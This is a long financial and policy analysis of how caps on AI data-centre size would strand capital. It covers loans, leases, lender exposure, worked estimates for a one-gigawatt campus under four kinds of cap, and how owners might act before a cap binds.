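Some of these loans last longer than the contracts. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that a $2.6 billion CoreWeave loan from August 2026 lasts about five years, while the customer contracts average about three. If CoreWeave repaid an equal amount each year, it would still owe $1.04 billion when the average contract ended, and would need new customers for three-year-old chips to repay the rest. The leases on CoreWeave's buildings run even longer, for 12 to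 15 years.

If the chips cost $2.9 billion and lost 30% of their value each year, they would be worth about $1 billion after three years, almost the same as the remaining debt. A cap that made it hard to find other users for the chips would leave the lenders short, though a 23% discount on the chips' value would create a shortfall of only about $270 million.

A cap could also end the contracts early. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as take-or-pay, but customers have to pay only for computing that CoreWeave makes available. If the law forced CoreWeave to switch off a customer's chips, CoreWeave would be failing to deliver. At Hyperion, by contrast, the landlord could still provide the building, so Meta would find it harder to stop paying.

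Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave*, identifies several clauses that could then matter:

- OpenAI can cancel an order after a 30-day delay caused by force majeure and recover any prepaid fees that CoreWeave has not yet earned. Meta has a similar right, but CoreWeave redacted the length of the delay.
- In four of the loans, a breach that would let the customer end the contract triggers a "cash trap". Money from the deal then stays with the lenders instead of passing to CoreWeave.
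- CoreWeave's parent company guarantees most of the loans, so lenders could also claim against its other assets. One loan of $8.5 billion has no such guarantee.

The refunds would make some customers creditors. CoreWeave expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months from November 2026, and it spends much of this kind of money on construction. A customer that cancelled might have to wait for its refund alongside CoreWeave's other creditors.

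Bond prices suggest the parent's unsecured lenders are in the weakest position. In late November, one of CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 17.9%, while a planned loan secured by chips and a Meta contract was expected to yield 7 to 7.5%. According to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026), the six-year loan will raise $4.3 billion, and investors ordered more than $8 billion.

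SpaceX, whose Colossus 2 campus has most of the capacity now above a one-gigawatt cap, has a stricter contract for some of its chips. Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX must pay rent to an SPV managed by the investment firm Apollo even if the equipment fails. If a cap idled chips under such a lease, SpaceX would bear the loss first, and the lenders would be at risk only if SpaceX ran out of money.

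### Default, early repayment and changes in law

A cap puts a borrower in default only if it causes the borrower to miss a payment or break another term of its loan, such as a minimum ratio of income to debt. Lenders can then usually demand the whole balance at once, which lawyers call acceleration. A cap that idled a tenth of a campus could therefore force the owner to repay all of a loan.

Quinn Emanuel expects private lenders to respond to defaults by seizing collateral, taking control of projects and asking courts to appoint receivers (independent managers who run a property for its creditors). Many data centre loans contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on others. A default at one capped site could therefore trigger defaults at sites that complied with the law.

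Lenders don't have to use these powers. If a forced sale would raise less than the debt, they may do better to accept lower payments for a few years. Many of these loans have only a handful of lenders and rarely trade, so Chicago Booth expects any losses to emerge gradually, through private renegotiations and lower valuations.

A contract may require early repayment even without a default. For example, if a guarantor makes a termination payment, the SPV may have to use it to repay debt. The lenders then recover their principal but lose the interest they expected, unless the contract adds compensation for early repayment. The guarantor risks having to pay several billion dollars at once instead of paying rent over many years.

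How a change-in-law clause affects lenders depends on what it lets the tenant do. Suppose an SPV owes $800 million on a building and a cap makes half the space unusable. If the tenant must keep paying full rent, the SPV can keep repaying the debt and the tenant bears the loss. If the tenant may end the lease on the unusable half, the SPV loses half its income and may default. If both sides must renegotiate, the outcome depends on who has more to lose from a dispute.

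A force majeure notice can reduce the market value of lenders' loans long before anyone misses a payment. Bloomberg reported that Oracle sent one to the developer of its New Mexico campus in September 2026, seeking to defer payments if the site was not ready in 2028. Oracle said such notices do not alone establish a delay. The Financial Times reported that the campus's $18 billion of loans were quoted at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, a paper loss of $1.6 billion to $2 billion.

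An SPV is meant to keep an asset separate from the rest of a company if the company goes bankrupt, but a court might not uphold that separation. Quinn Emanuel warns that creditors could ask a court to treat the sale of equipment to an SPV as a disguised loan, or to combine the SPV's assets and debts with the company's. If they succeeded, lenders who thought they had first claim on a particular set of chips might have to share them with other creditors.

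Outsiders often cannot tell who would bear the loss from a cap because the crucial terms are secret. Meta has not published all the conditions of its Hyperion guarantee, and CoreWeave redacted the names of the customers behind two of its loans. A regulator estimating who would lose would need the power to see the full leases, loan agreements and guarantees.

### Leases that have not begun

Companies have also signed leases on many unfinished data centres. The rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of future lease payments at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*). Leases that had not yet begun accounted for $662 billion of this, more than the five companies' combined debt as Moody's measures it.

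American accounting rules keep these payments off the balance sheet because the landlord has not yet provided the building. Renewals and guarantees can stay off it for longer:

| Promise | When the company records a liability |
|---|---|
| Rent under a signed lease | when the lease begins |
| Rent under an option to renew | when renewal is "reasonably certain", or more than about 70% likely |
| Residual value guarantee | when the lease will probably end without renewal |

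If a company thinks it has a 60% chance of renewing a lease, it records neither the later rent, because renewal is not certain enough, nor the guarantee it could owe if it left, because leaving is not probable. Yet it will have to do one or the other, and either could cost billions. Meta has recorded no liability for the $28 billion guarantee at Hyperion. David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, said that the companies had not used clever structuring to avoid a liability on the $662 billion, and that the liability would appear once the leases began.

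The totals have grown since. By October 2026, Meta alone had $355.7 billion of leases that had not begun, almost twice as much as in March, according to the Chinese news site 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). It had also promised to buy $454.5 billion of computing, electricity, equipment and other goods, a figure Rijo also reports in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (2026).

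These sums are not estimates of stranded value, because they add up undiscounted payments over as long as 30 years and cover many buildings that would comply with a cap. Rent also repays the cost of the building, so adding it to construction costs would count the building twice. Two companies' commitments can overlap as well. If Meta promises to rent chips from CoreWeave, the same money appears in Meta's purchase commitments and in CoreWeave's expected revenue, and CoreWeave's lenders may treat it as security.

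The leases are more useful for showing who would pay. A company with a ten-year lease on a site above the cap may owe rent from the day the building opens, even if it never installs a chip there.

### How much the financial system could lose

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, has tried to map the debt behind AI infrastructure. His main categories come to a little over $1 trillion:

| Type of debt | Amount | What usually repays it |
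|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the largest technology companies | $520bn | the company's whole business |
| Loans to data centre projects | $250bn | rent from particular sites |
| Private credit | $200bn (Hepp's estimate) | varies by deal |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60bn | mostly rent from pools of data centres |
| Loans to specialist computing companies, secured on chips and other assets | $35bn | customer contracts and chip sales |

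Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Hepp leaves out supplier guarantees such as Broadcom's because nobody can measure them reliably.

A cap would affect these lenders very differently. Amazon could lose the use of 37 megawatts at New Carlisle and still pay its bondholders from other income, but an SPV with one campus and one tenant would have little other income with which to pay its lenders.

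Hepp's stress test assumes that AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value. He estimates that lenders would then lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6 to 13% of the debt in the table. Private credit funds and other specialist AI lenders would take the first losses, which would pass to the pension plans, endowments and insurers that invest in them. Banks would usually lose less because their loans come earlier in the order of repayment.

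The stress test models a market fall, not a cap. The operating capacity above a one-gigawatt cap on IT power originally cost $11 billion to $14 billion. Even if lenders had financed all of it and recovered nothing, they would lose less than a quarter of Hepp's lower figure. A cap would also tend to raise rents at sites that could keep running, whereas rents would probably drop if demand collapsed generally.

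A much lower cap could come closer to Hepp's scenario. At the five largest campuses, the capacity above a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per site originally cost $150 billion to $194 billion. Lenders financed only part of that, but investors might also conclude that AI companies would never earn as much as expected. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), explains how such a change in expectations could reinforce itself. Long contracts raise the value of companies, higher values help them borrow, and the loans pay for more construction. If investors lost confidence in the contracts, companies would find it harder to borrow and to refinance old debt.

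At the start of 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, judged that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate" (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026, *Financing the AI boom*). They put private credit to AI companies at over $200 billion, or almost 8% of all private credit lending. AI loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. Spending on data centres and chip factories was about 1% of American GDP, half the size of the rise in IT investment during the dot-com boom.

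But Aldasoro and colleagues also found that private lenders charged AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers. Share prices at the time implied that AI companies would earn exceptional profits. The researchers concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. They thought private credit to AI companies could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030.

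Regulators have been more worried about private credit as a whole. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has warned that companies could suddenly lose access to this credit and that stress could spread to banks and large investors, according to Invezz's *Nvidia, Meta, Tesla are worth trillions, but who funds this AI boom?* (2026). In May the European Central Bank published a study of recent strains in the market, *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026).

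Banks' direct exposure looks small. According to Quinn Emanuel, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found in February 2026 that lending to AI-related industries averaged 0.8% of banks' assets. But banks also lend to the private credit funds, and American life insurers have nearly $1 trillion in private credit. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have invested in the Blue Owl fund behind Hyperion, so if Meta's guarantee failed, some of the loss could reach retired public employees.

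## A worked estimate for a one-gigawatt campus under four kinds of cap

Suppose a campus has one gigawatt of IT power and cost $44 billion: $30 billion for computing equipment and $14 billion for the facility (land, buildings, cooling and power works). The owner installed all the chips at the same time. The equipment lasts five years and the facility 20, and each loses an equal share of its original cost every year.

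The costs are from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate. Epoch AI now uses $38 billion. In October 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a complete gigawatt site at about $50 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026). With the same split between equipment and facility, the capital figures below would be about 14% lower at $38 billion and 14% higher at $50 billion.

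The owner's loss from a cap is:

stranded value = remaining value of the excluded part − salvage value + unavoidable contract payments − costs saved

In this example, original cost less the yearly write-off stands in for the remaining value. Unavoidable contract payments include minimum power charges.

Costs saved are easy to count twice. Epoch AI assumes in its model of a gigawatt campus that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overhead add 14%. Half the campus would then use about $296 million of electricity a year. An analyst who starts from lost revenue has to subtract that saving, but one who starts from the value of the equipment should not, because a buyer would already have considered the electricity bill when deciding what to pay. Costs saved are therefore zero in the estimates below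 until the comparison with revenue.

### The value of the excluded half

A limit of 500 megawatts of IT power would exclude half the campus. The value at risk depends on the campus's age:

| Age in years | Chips in the excluded half | Facility in the excluded half | Total | Facility's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15bn | $7bn | $22bn | 32% |
| 1 | $12bn | $6.65bn | $18.65bn | 36% |
| 2 | $9bn | $6.3bn | $15.3bn | 41% |
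| 3 | $6bn | $5.95bn | $11.95bn | 50% |
| 4 | $3bn | $5.6bn | $8.6bn | 65% |
| 5, before any replacement | $0 | $5.25bn | $5.25bn | 100% |

When a cap is imposed on a new campus, most of the possible loss is in its chips. By year five the chips have no book value, so almost all the possible loss is in the buildings, cooling and power equipment.

### Four rules compared

A freeze would let the owner keep and replace everything on the site but add nothing. A replacement limit would bring the campus down to 500 megawatts only as its chips wear out. A relocation limit would require the campus to cut to 500 megawatts immediately but let smaller sites use the surplus chips. A withdrawal limit would require the same immediate cut and forbid anyone from using the surplus chips.

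The table assumes that relocated chips sell at a 23% discount, as in SpaceX's late-2026 offer to rent out a used cluster. It also assumes the owner recovers 30% of the surplus facility's remaining value, roughly the middle of the earlier range for capacity that can no longer house AI computers. The table does not yet include a minimum power charge.

| Rule | Stranded value if the law takes effect in year two | Stranded value if it takes effect in year five | What the figure leaves out |
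|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | $0 | $0 | unfinished buildings, lost chances to expand |
| Replacement limit | $3.7bn, in year five | $3.7bn | profit on chips the owner would have bought later |
| Relocation limit | $6.5bn | $3.7bn | transport, time in storage |
| Withdrawal limit | $13.4bn | $3.7bn | scrap value, cost of storing or destroying chips |

For the relocation limit in year two, the calculation is:

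$9bn + $6.3bn − $6.9bn from the chips − $1.9bn from the facility = $6.5bn

If nobody may use the surplus chips, the $6.9 billion disappears and the loss rises to $13.4 billion. In year five, the three 500-megawatt limits cost the same because the chips have already lost their value.

The freeze costs nothing only if the campus is finished. Large sites usually open in stages, so an operating campus may still have halls under construction. If the owner had spent $3.5 billion of the $7 billion needed for a 500-megawatt extension and could recover 30% of the amount spent, a freeze would strand about $2.5 billion.

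A freeze on processing speed would also be stricter than a freeze on power. If the replacement chips in year five did twice as much work per watt, the campus would match its old speed with 500 megawatts, and half of the facility would be surplus. The loss would be $3.7 billion, the same as under the replacement limit.

Under the replacement limit, the $3.7 billion loss comes three years after a law passed in year two. Discounted at 7%, it is worth $3.0 billion when the law passes. An immediate withdrawal limit would cost about $10 billion more because it would take 500 megawatts of computing out of use three years sooner. The relocation limit would cost $3.5 billion more than the replacement limit but would move the computing without reducing it.

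Installing equipment at a new site can take six months, according to 中国证券报's *黄仁勋，算了一笔100亿美元的账* (2026), a Chinese report on a speech by Huang. In that time, the surplus chips' value would fall from $9 billion to $7.5 billion. They would then sell for $5.8 billion instead of $6.9 billion, bringing the loss to about $7.6 billion.

Nvidia is preparing a containerised system that it says could cut installation time to as little as 14 days where power, cooling and network connections are ready. Deliveries should begin in early 2027. But the containers arrive with equipment installed and tested, so they may do little to speed up the installation of used racks.

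The smaller sites might also need new buildings, which would cost about $7 billion for 500 megawatts. Adding that to the loss on the old facility would overstate the total loss, because most of the money would pay for the new buildings' 20 years of future use.

### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table changes one assumption at a time. For the replacement limit, the loss occurs in year five, except in the last row, where it occurs from year five onwards.

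| Assumption | Replacement limit | Relocation limit, year two | Withdrawal limit, year two | Relocation limit, year five | Withdrawal limit, year five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $3.7bn | $6.5bn | $13.4bn | $3.7bn | $3.7bn |
| Chips lose 30% of their value each year | $3.7bn | $6.1bn | $11.8bn | $4.3bn | $6.2bn |
| Facility has no salvage value | $5.3bn | $8.4bn | $15.3bn | $5.3bn | $5.3bn |
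| 85% minimum power charge | $4.4bn | $7.4bn | $14.3bn | $4.4bn | $4.4bn |
| Owner replaces chips in stages | $3.4bn | not applicable | not applicable | $4.5bn | $7.4bn |

If the surplus chips lose 30% of their value each year, they are worth $7.4 billion in year two instead of $9 billion, and $2.5 billion in year five instead of nothing.

NVIDIA would expect the chips to lose value more slowly. It argues that software updates let installed chips do more work, and that the A100 is on course for a useful life of ten years. With equal yearly write-offs over ten years, the surplus chips would be worth $12 billion in year two, and the withdrawal limit would strand $16.4 billion. Over three years, the chips would be worth $5 billion in year two, and the limit would strand $9.4 billion.

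Van Nieuwerburgh compares loans secured on chips with aircraft finance, where a lender can also repossess the equipment and lease it to someone else. He considers chips riskier because they have shorter economic lives and depend more on changes in AI models and demand. For the same reason, an analyst should show results for several chip lives.

If the facility is worth nothing to anyone else, the loss in year two rises by $1.9 billion. The facility is more likely to be worthless to others under a withdrawal limit that covers many sites, because AI companies would then buy less secondhand power equipment.

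For the minimum power charge, suppose the campus has contracted for 1,140 megawatts, enough for its computers and cooling, and must pay for at least 85% of that, or 969 megawatts. After the cut it can use only 570 megawatts, so it pays for 399 it cannot use. At the rate given earlier, $330,000 per megawatt a year for wires and power plants, that costs $132 million a year. If ten years remain on the contract, the present value of those payments is $0.9 billion at a 7% discount rate.

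The wording of the charge could change this figure. If the charge covered only the wires, the ten years of payments would be worth about $0.3 billion. If the contract required the owner to keep buying 85% as much electricity as it used before the cut, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the payments would be worth $1.5 billion, less whatever the owner earned by reselling the power.

Replacing chips in stages makes the largest difference in year five. If the chips by then ranged evenly in age from new to five years old, they would be worth $15 billion in total and would stay near that level as long as the owner kept replacing them. The older half would be worth $3.75 billion and the newer half $11.25 billion.

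An owner who could choose would remove the older half of the chips. If each building held chips of mixed ages and the owner had to close whole buildings, the surplus chips would be worth $7.5 billion, and the withdrawal limit would strand about $11 billion. A legislature that delays an immediate cap, hoping the chips will wear out, may therefore save much less than it expects.

The replacement limit works better at such a campus. The owner would stop replacing the oldest chips, and the campus would shrink to 500 megawatts over two and a half years without stranding any chips. The facility would lose about $3.4 billion, slightly less than in the original example because its parts would be older on average when they became surplus.

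### Revenue per gigawatt

Owners may measure their loss by the income they would have earned. Estimates of yearly revenue per gigawatt run from about $10 billion to more than $100 billion, partly because some measure rent for the chips and others measure what AI companies earn by using them.

| Source of revenue | Revenue per GW each year | 500 MW over three years |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total sales, 2025 | $10.5bn | $16bn |
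| Ordinary chip rental | $12bn | $18bn |
| Contracts of five years or more | $10bn to just under $20bn | $15bn to just under $30bn |
| Sales needed for a 10% return | $19bn | $28bn |
| Huang's example, close to the price of three-to-six-month deals | $40bn | $60bn |
| Simulated sales of access to leading AI models | over $100bn | over $150bn |

The OpenAI figure comes from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), in which the company's chief financial officer reported annualised revenue of more than $20 billion on about 1.9 gigawatts. The ratio was about $10 billion per gigawatt in both 2023 and 2024. Friar argues that OpenAI would have earned more with more computing capacity. That is plausible, but the steady ratio does not prove it, since a company with growing sales also buys more capacity.

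*SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) gives the figures for ordinary rental and simulated sales. The rental figure of $12 billion assumes $3 per chip-hour, but the paper also reports that large amounts of capacity available at short notice can cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. The simulated sales estimate of more than $100 billion is for OpenAI or Anthropic selling access to its models on Nvidia's GB300 chips. OpenAI's actual average is much lower, partly because the company also uses its computers for training, research and free users.

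Huang used $40 billion a year as an example to explain the cost of delay. A site earning that much would lose $10 billion in revenue by opening three months late. He was introducing Nvidia's faster installation system, so a high cost of delay helped his case. But $40 billion was close to what market rents implied. The calculation that gives $12 billion at $3 an hour would give about $43 billion at the late-November B300 rent of $10.85 an hour.

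The main question is how long such prices will last. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Huang's figure with builders' published contracts. Deals of three to six months pay about $40 billion per gigawatt a year, while deals of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of that. For a campus whose chips have three years left, the long contracts are the better guide because they show what buyers and sellers accepted for several years of use.

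The price needed to repay new investment is also well below $40 billion. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes an update to Van Nieuwerburgh's model, in which American AI sites with a combined 188 gigawatts would need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year, or $19 billion per gigawatt, to earn a 10% return. If the computing equipment lasted three years instead of six, they would need $30 billion per gigawatt. The model estimates the revenue investors need but does not predict that they will get it. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that today's shortage is a poor guide to prices once the sites now under construction have opened.

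### Comparing forgone profit with stranded capital

Suppose the campus rents out its chips for $12 billion per gigawatt a year. The excluded half would bring in $6 billion a year. At Abilene's operating cost per megawatt, it would cost about $0.45 billion a year to run, leaving a yearly profit of $5.55 billion. In year two the chips have three years left, and the profit from those years has a present value of $13.8 billion at a 10% discount rate.

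Over the same three years, the owner would have used up about $10 billion of capital, with $9 billion in chips and $1.05 billion in the facility. The profit is worth somewhat more than that capital because it includes a return on the investment.

At $40 billion per gigawatt, the three years of profit would be worth almost $49 billion, compared with $11 billion to $24 billion at the prices in long contracts. Adding the facility's later value to the contract-based range and subtracting its salvage value gives a stranded value of about $13 billion to $26 billion under the withdrawal limit. The original estimate of $13.4 billion is near the bottom of that range, so original cost less depreciation will probably understate the loss on a young campus while computing remains scarce.

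Owners will probably cite the larger number because it makes a cap look more expensive to legislators and supports a larger claim for compensation. The number can stay high even when the chips' book value is close to zero, especially if the owner includes profits from chips it has not yet bought. An owner may sincerely expect to earn that money, but a legislator should ask which part of it depends on assets already in place.

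The gap between revenue and profit is also wide at AI companies. Tunguz (2026), in *Revenue per Megawatt & The AI Model Factory*, quotes an estimate that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt, against computing costs of $10 million to $15 million, which implies a gross margin of 70 to 80%. After paying for training and staff, however, Anthropic's operating profit in its first profitable quarter was $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, or about 5%. If it lost 500 megawatts, its profit would fall by more than 5% of the lost revenue, because most of the training and staff costs would remain unless it cut them too.

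### When forgone profit is a loss to society

Whether an owner's forgone profit is also a loss to society depends mostly on what happens to the chips. Under the relocation limit, owners of other sites earn much of the income that the campus owner loses. Society loses the remaining use of the old facility, the money spent on moving the chips, and the computing that customers go without while the chips are idle.

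Under the withdrawal limit, customers lose computing that no other site immediately replaces. The rent they would have paid, minus the value of the electricity and other resources saved, is then a reasonable minimum for the social loss. This can hold even when a shortage has pushed the rent far above the cost of running the chips, because customers willing to pay that rent value the computing at least that much. Some would have paid more, so the owner's lost profit leaves out part of what customers lose.

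Some of the income lost to a cap would also have come at the expense of rivals. If Anthropic lost 500 megawatts and its customers moved to OpenAI, and OpenAI had spare capacity, Anthropic's lost sales would greatly overstate the social loss. If every company was already short of computing capacity, some customers would have to go without it.

These calculations exclude the harm that the cap might prevent. If the computing would have helped train a dangerous model, its revenue does not measure its value to society, because the people exposed to the danger were not part of the sale.

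### Errors in published estimates

A reader can check a published estimate for these mistakes:

- Mixing IT power with facility power. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate is $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Using the higher figure for both would overstate the cost of a gigawatt of facility power by almost half.
- Converting the cap but not the campus. If the 500-megawatt limit meant facility power and overhead added 30%, the campus could keep only 385 megawatts of computing equipment. The excluded part would be worth $18.8 billion in year two, instead of $15.3 billion.
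- Leaving out the chips. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* reports that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month, based on a construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt. Adding chips at Epoch AI's $30 million per megawatt would make the payback time about 12 times as long.
- Using original cost as the loss. Half the example campus cost $22 billion, but a relocation limit in year two would strand less than a third of that.
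- Applying an average chip value when the owner can choose what to remove. At a campus with chips of mixed ages, this would double the estimated value of the surplus chips, from $3.75 billion to $7.5 billion.
- Counting the same value twice. Adding forgone profit to the value of the chips does this, and so does adding the debt secured on them.
- Treating a long contract as guaranteed income. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion over three years. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion is assured at any time.
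- Counting revenue from future chips without the cost of buying them. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the excluded half would earn $48 billion over eight years. But the owner would have to spend about $15 billion on replacement chips in year five and $3.6 billion on running costs.
- Using today's resale prices for a law that would leave the chips with few legal buyers.
- Blaming the cap for a fall in prices that would have happened anyway. If rents were going to fall from $40 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt as new sites opened, an estimate based on $40 billion would count the whole drop as a cost of the law.

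## How owners, lenders and governments act before a cap binds

A cap would become public months or years before it took effect, giving owners time to respond. Some might stop building, while others might build faster because they expected the law to spare existing sites or compensate their owners. These choices could change the amount of capital at risk more than any assumption about chip lives or resale prices.

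### Building now or waiting

An owner can't undo most of the spending on a data hall, so there is some value in waiting until the law is clear. Suppose an owner could add 500 megawatts to a campus for $22 billion. Without a cap, the extension would be worth $25 billion. Under a cap that let the owner sell the surplus chips, it would be worth about $14 billion. If there is a 10% chance of a cap, building now is worth:

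0.9 × $25bn + 0.1 × $14bn − $22bn = $1.9bn

The owner could instead wait a year for the legislature to vote and build only if the cap fails. Discounted at 10%, that is worth:

0.9 × ($25bn − $22bn) ÷ 1.1 = $2.5bn

Waiting is therefore better, even though building now would be profitable on average. But when computing is scarce, a year's delay also means missing a year of high rents. If the missed rents reduced the extension's value by $2 billion, waiting would be worth only $0.8 billion and the owner would build immediately.

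The owner's decision also depends on what kind of cap it expects. The next table leaves out the option to wait.

| What the owner expects from a cap | Value of the extension under the cap | When building pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use the surplus chips | $2bn | if the chance of a cap is below 13% |
| Smaller sites may buy the surplus chips | $14bn | if the chance is below 27% |
| The government repays the original cost | $22bn | unless a cap is certain |
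| Existing sites are exempt, new ones banned | $30bn | always |

In the last row, the ban makes existing capacity scarcer and more valuable, so a greater chance of a cap makes building more attractive.

### Evidence from climate policy

Economists have studied both responses in energy markets. An oil field owner who expects a future carbon price may pump faster while oil is still worth more, which raises emissions before the policy starts. This is called the green paradox. Investors in coal plants instead have an incentive to build less, because a new plant needs decades of income to repay its cost.

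Nico Bauer and colleagues compared the two effects in a 2018 study using two models of energy and the economy, according to Green Fiscal Policy Network's *Divestment prevails over the green paradox when anticipating strong future climate policies*. They tested various starting dates for carbon prices that reached between $25 and $300 per tonne by 2050. In the models, investors began to leave coal power ten years before the carbon price took effect, and emissions fell by 5 to 20% in the meantime, according to PIK's *Coal phase-out* (2018). Oil producers sometimes pumped more, but this had a much smaller effect. Anticipation raised total emissions only when the carbon price started very late, around 2050, and at a very low level.

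These are simulations, and Bauer's team assumed that governments could commit to a policy years ahead and that investors would believe them. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) also finds at most a small green paradox, and it too assumes that everyone knows the future carbon price. Uncertainty can change the result. In one case in *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (2024), a climate policy is equally likely to arrive at any time, and fossil fuel producers emit more until it does.

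In *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors’ Expectations*, Sen and von Schickfus (2019) studied how investors reacted to a German plan to burn less lignite, a soft brown coal. In March 2015 the government proposed that power plants more than 20 years old pay a levy of up to €20 per tonne on carbon dioxide emitted above an allowance. Sen and von Schickfus calculated that the levy would cut the profits of RWE, the utility with the most lignite, by 18%. After protests, the government decided in July to pay owners to take some plants out of the market. Later that summer, the German parliament's research service and then the European Commission questioned whether those payments would break European rules on state aid.

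For each announcement, they compared the utilities' share returns over five trading days with what the German stock market's movements would normally predict.

| Stage | RWE | E.ON |
|---|---|---|
| Levy without compensation | +1.2% | +1.1% |
| Payments to close plants | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| Doubts about the payments | −10.2% | −7.2% |

Only the falls in the last row were statistically significant. Trading in electricity futures jumped on the day news of the levy came out, which suggests that the levy was a surprise even though share prices did not react. Sen and von Schickfus conclude that shareholders had expected compensation from the start and became worried only when they might not get it.

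The size of the falls is less reliable than the pattern. RWE also announced disappointing earnings in August. E.ON's shares did not react to the August report on state aid but fell 22% around the Commission's announcement in September, a surprisingly large drop for a company with only 8% of its capacity in old lignite plants. Sen and von Schickfus checked for other news and concluded that it did not explain their results.

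Owners of AI campuses may also expect compensation. If they do, announcing a cap may not discourage them from building, and later refusing to pay could cause a sudden fall in share prices. CESifo's *Climate Policy, Stranded Assets, and Investors' Expectations*, a summary of the same research, advises governments to give clear signals about both their phase-out plans and any compensation.

### Why AI companies might rush

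Coal investors leave early because they take so long to recover the cost of a plant. Campus owners can recover the cost of chips much faster, so they might keep installing them until shortly before a cap takes effect.

Suppose the 500-megawatt extension opens on the day a government announces a cap, and the cap takes effect 18 months later. At an ordinary rent of $12 billion per gigawatt a year, the extension would earn about $8.3 billion after running costs. Selling the chips at a 23% discount and recovering 30% of the facility's remaining value would bring in another $10 billion. The total is $3.7 billion less than the extension's cost, so an owner who knew the cap was coming would not build it.

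But at the late-2026 price for short-term contracts, about $40 billion per gigawatt a year, the extension would earn $29 billion in 18 months, well above its full cost. Even an extension that opened with only six months left would roughly break even. A short notice period may therefore do little to discourage building during a shortage, though long-term contracts pay much less.

A version of the green paradox also applies to AI companies. A company that expects a limit on large training runs can start them sooner and may be able to keep using the resulting models after the limit takes effect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states expecting a worldwide ban could also stockpile chips to keep unmonitored computing power afterwards. Nobody has yet measured either effect, but both could be larger than the green paradox in Bauer's models.

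### What an 18-month notice period would let owners finish

The largest AI campuses go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI usually assumes that a data hall begins operating 150 days after its roof is finished. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held it with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000.

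Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House of Representatives, would take effect after 18 months (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Instead of a campus cap, the draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require limits on the growth of AI capabilities or on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include computing power.

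If Congress had passed a one-gigawatt cap on IT power in early December 2026 with the same delay, the cap would apply from early June 2028. By then, the owners of three sites plan to have added more than three gigawatts.

| Site | IT power now | Planned by June 2028 | Above the cap in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | 531 MW |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 925 MW |
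| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | 1,263 MW |
| Total | 2,652 MW | 5,719 MW | 2,719 MW |

Stargate New Mexico could add another 750 megawatts above the cap if it were finished by then, but Epoch AI gives its completion date only as 2028. The table also leaves out Hyperion, because Epoch AI's November estimates of its completion date range from 2028 to the end of 2029.

The capacity above the cap would be almost ten times today's 283 megawatts. At Epoch AI's rate, it would have cost $103 billion to build, compared with $11 billion for today's excess. If all of it were new and the owners could sell the chips to smaller sites, the cap would strand about $39 billion, compared with about $4 billion if it took effect immediately. Owners could reduce the loss by removing their oldest chips first.

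Construction delays could make these totals much smaller. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but it now expects the second quarter of 2028. If the site were still below one gigawatt when the cap took effect, the capacity above the cap would fall to 1,456 megawatts, which would have cost about $55 billion.

Other sites have missed their dates. In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would have 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November. At the end of November, the campus was not among the five largest sites, the smallest of which had 769,000.

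Extending the seven-month doubling would exaggerate what owners could finish. It implies that the largest site would have almost nine million H100-equivalents by June 2028, but Epoch AI's June forecast showed no site with more than 3.7 million by then.

### Whether investment makes restraint harder

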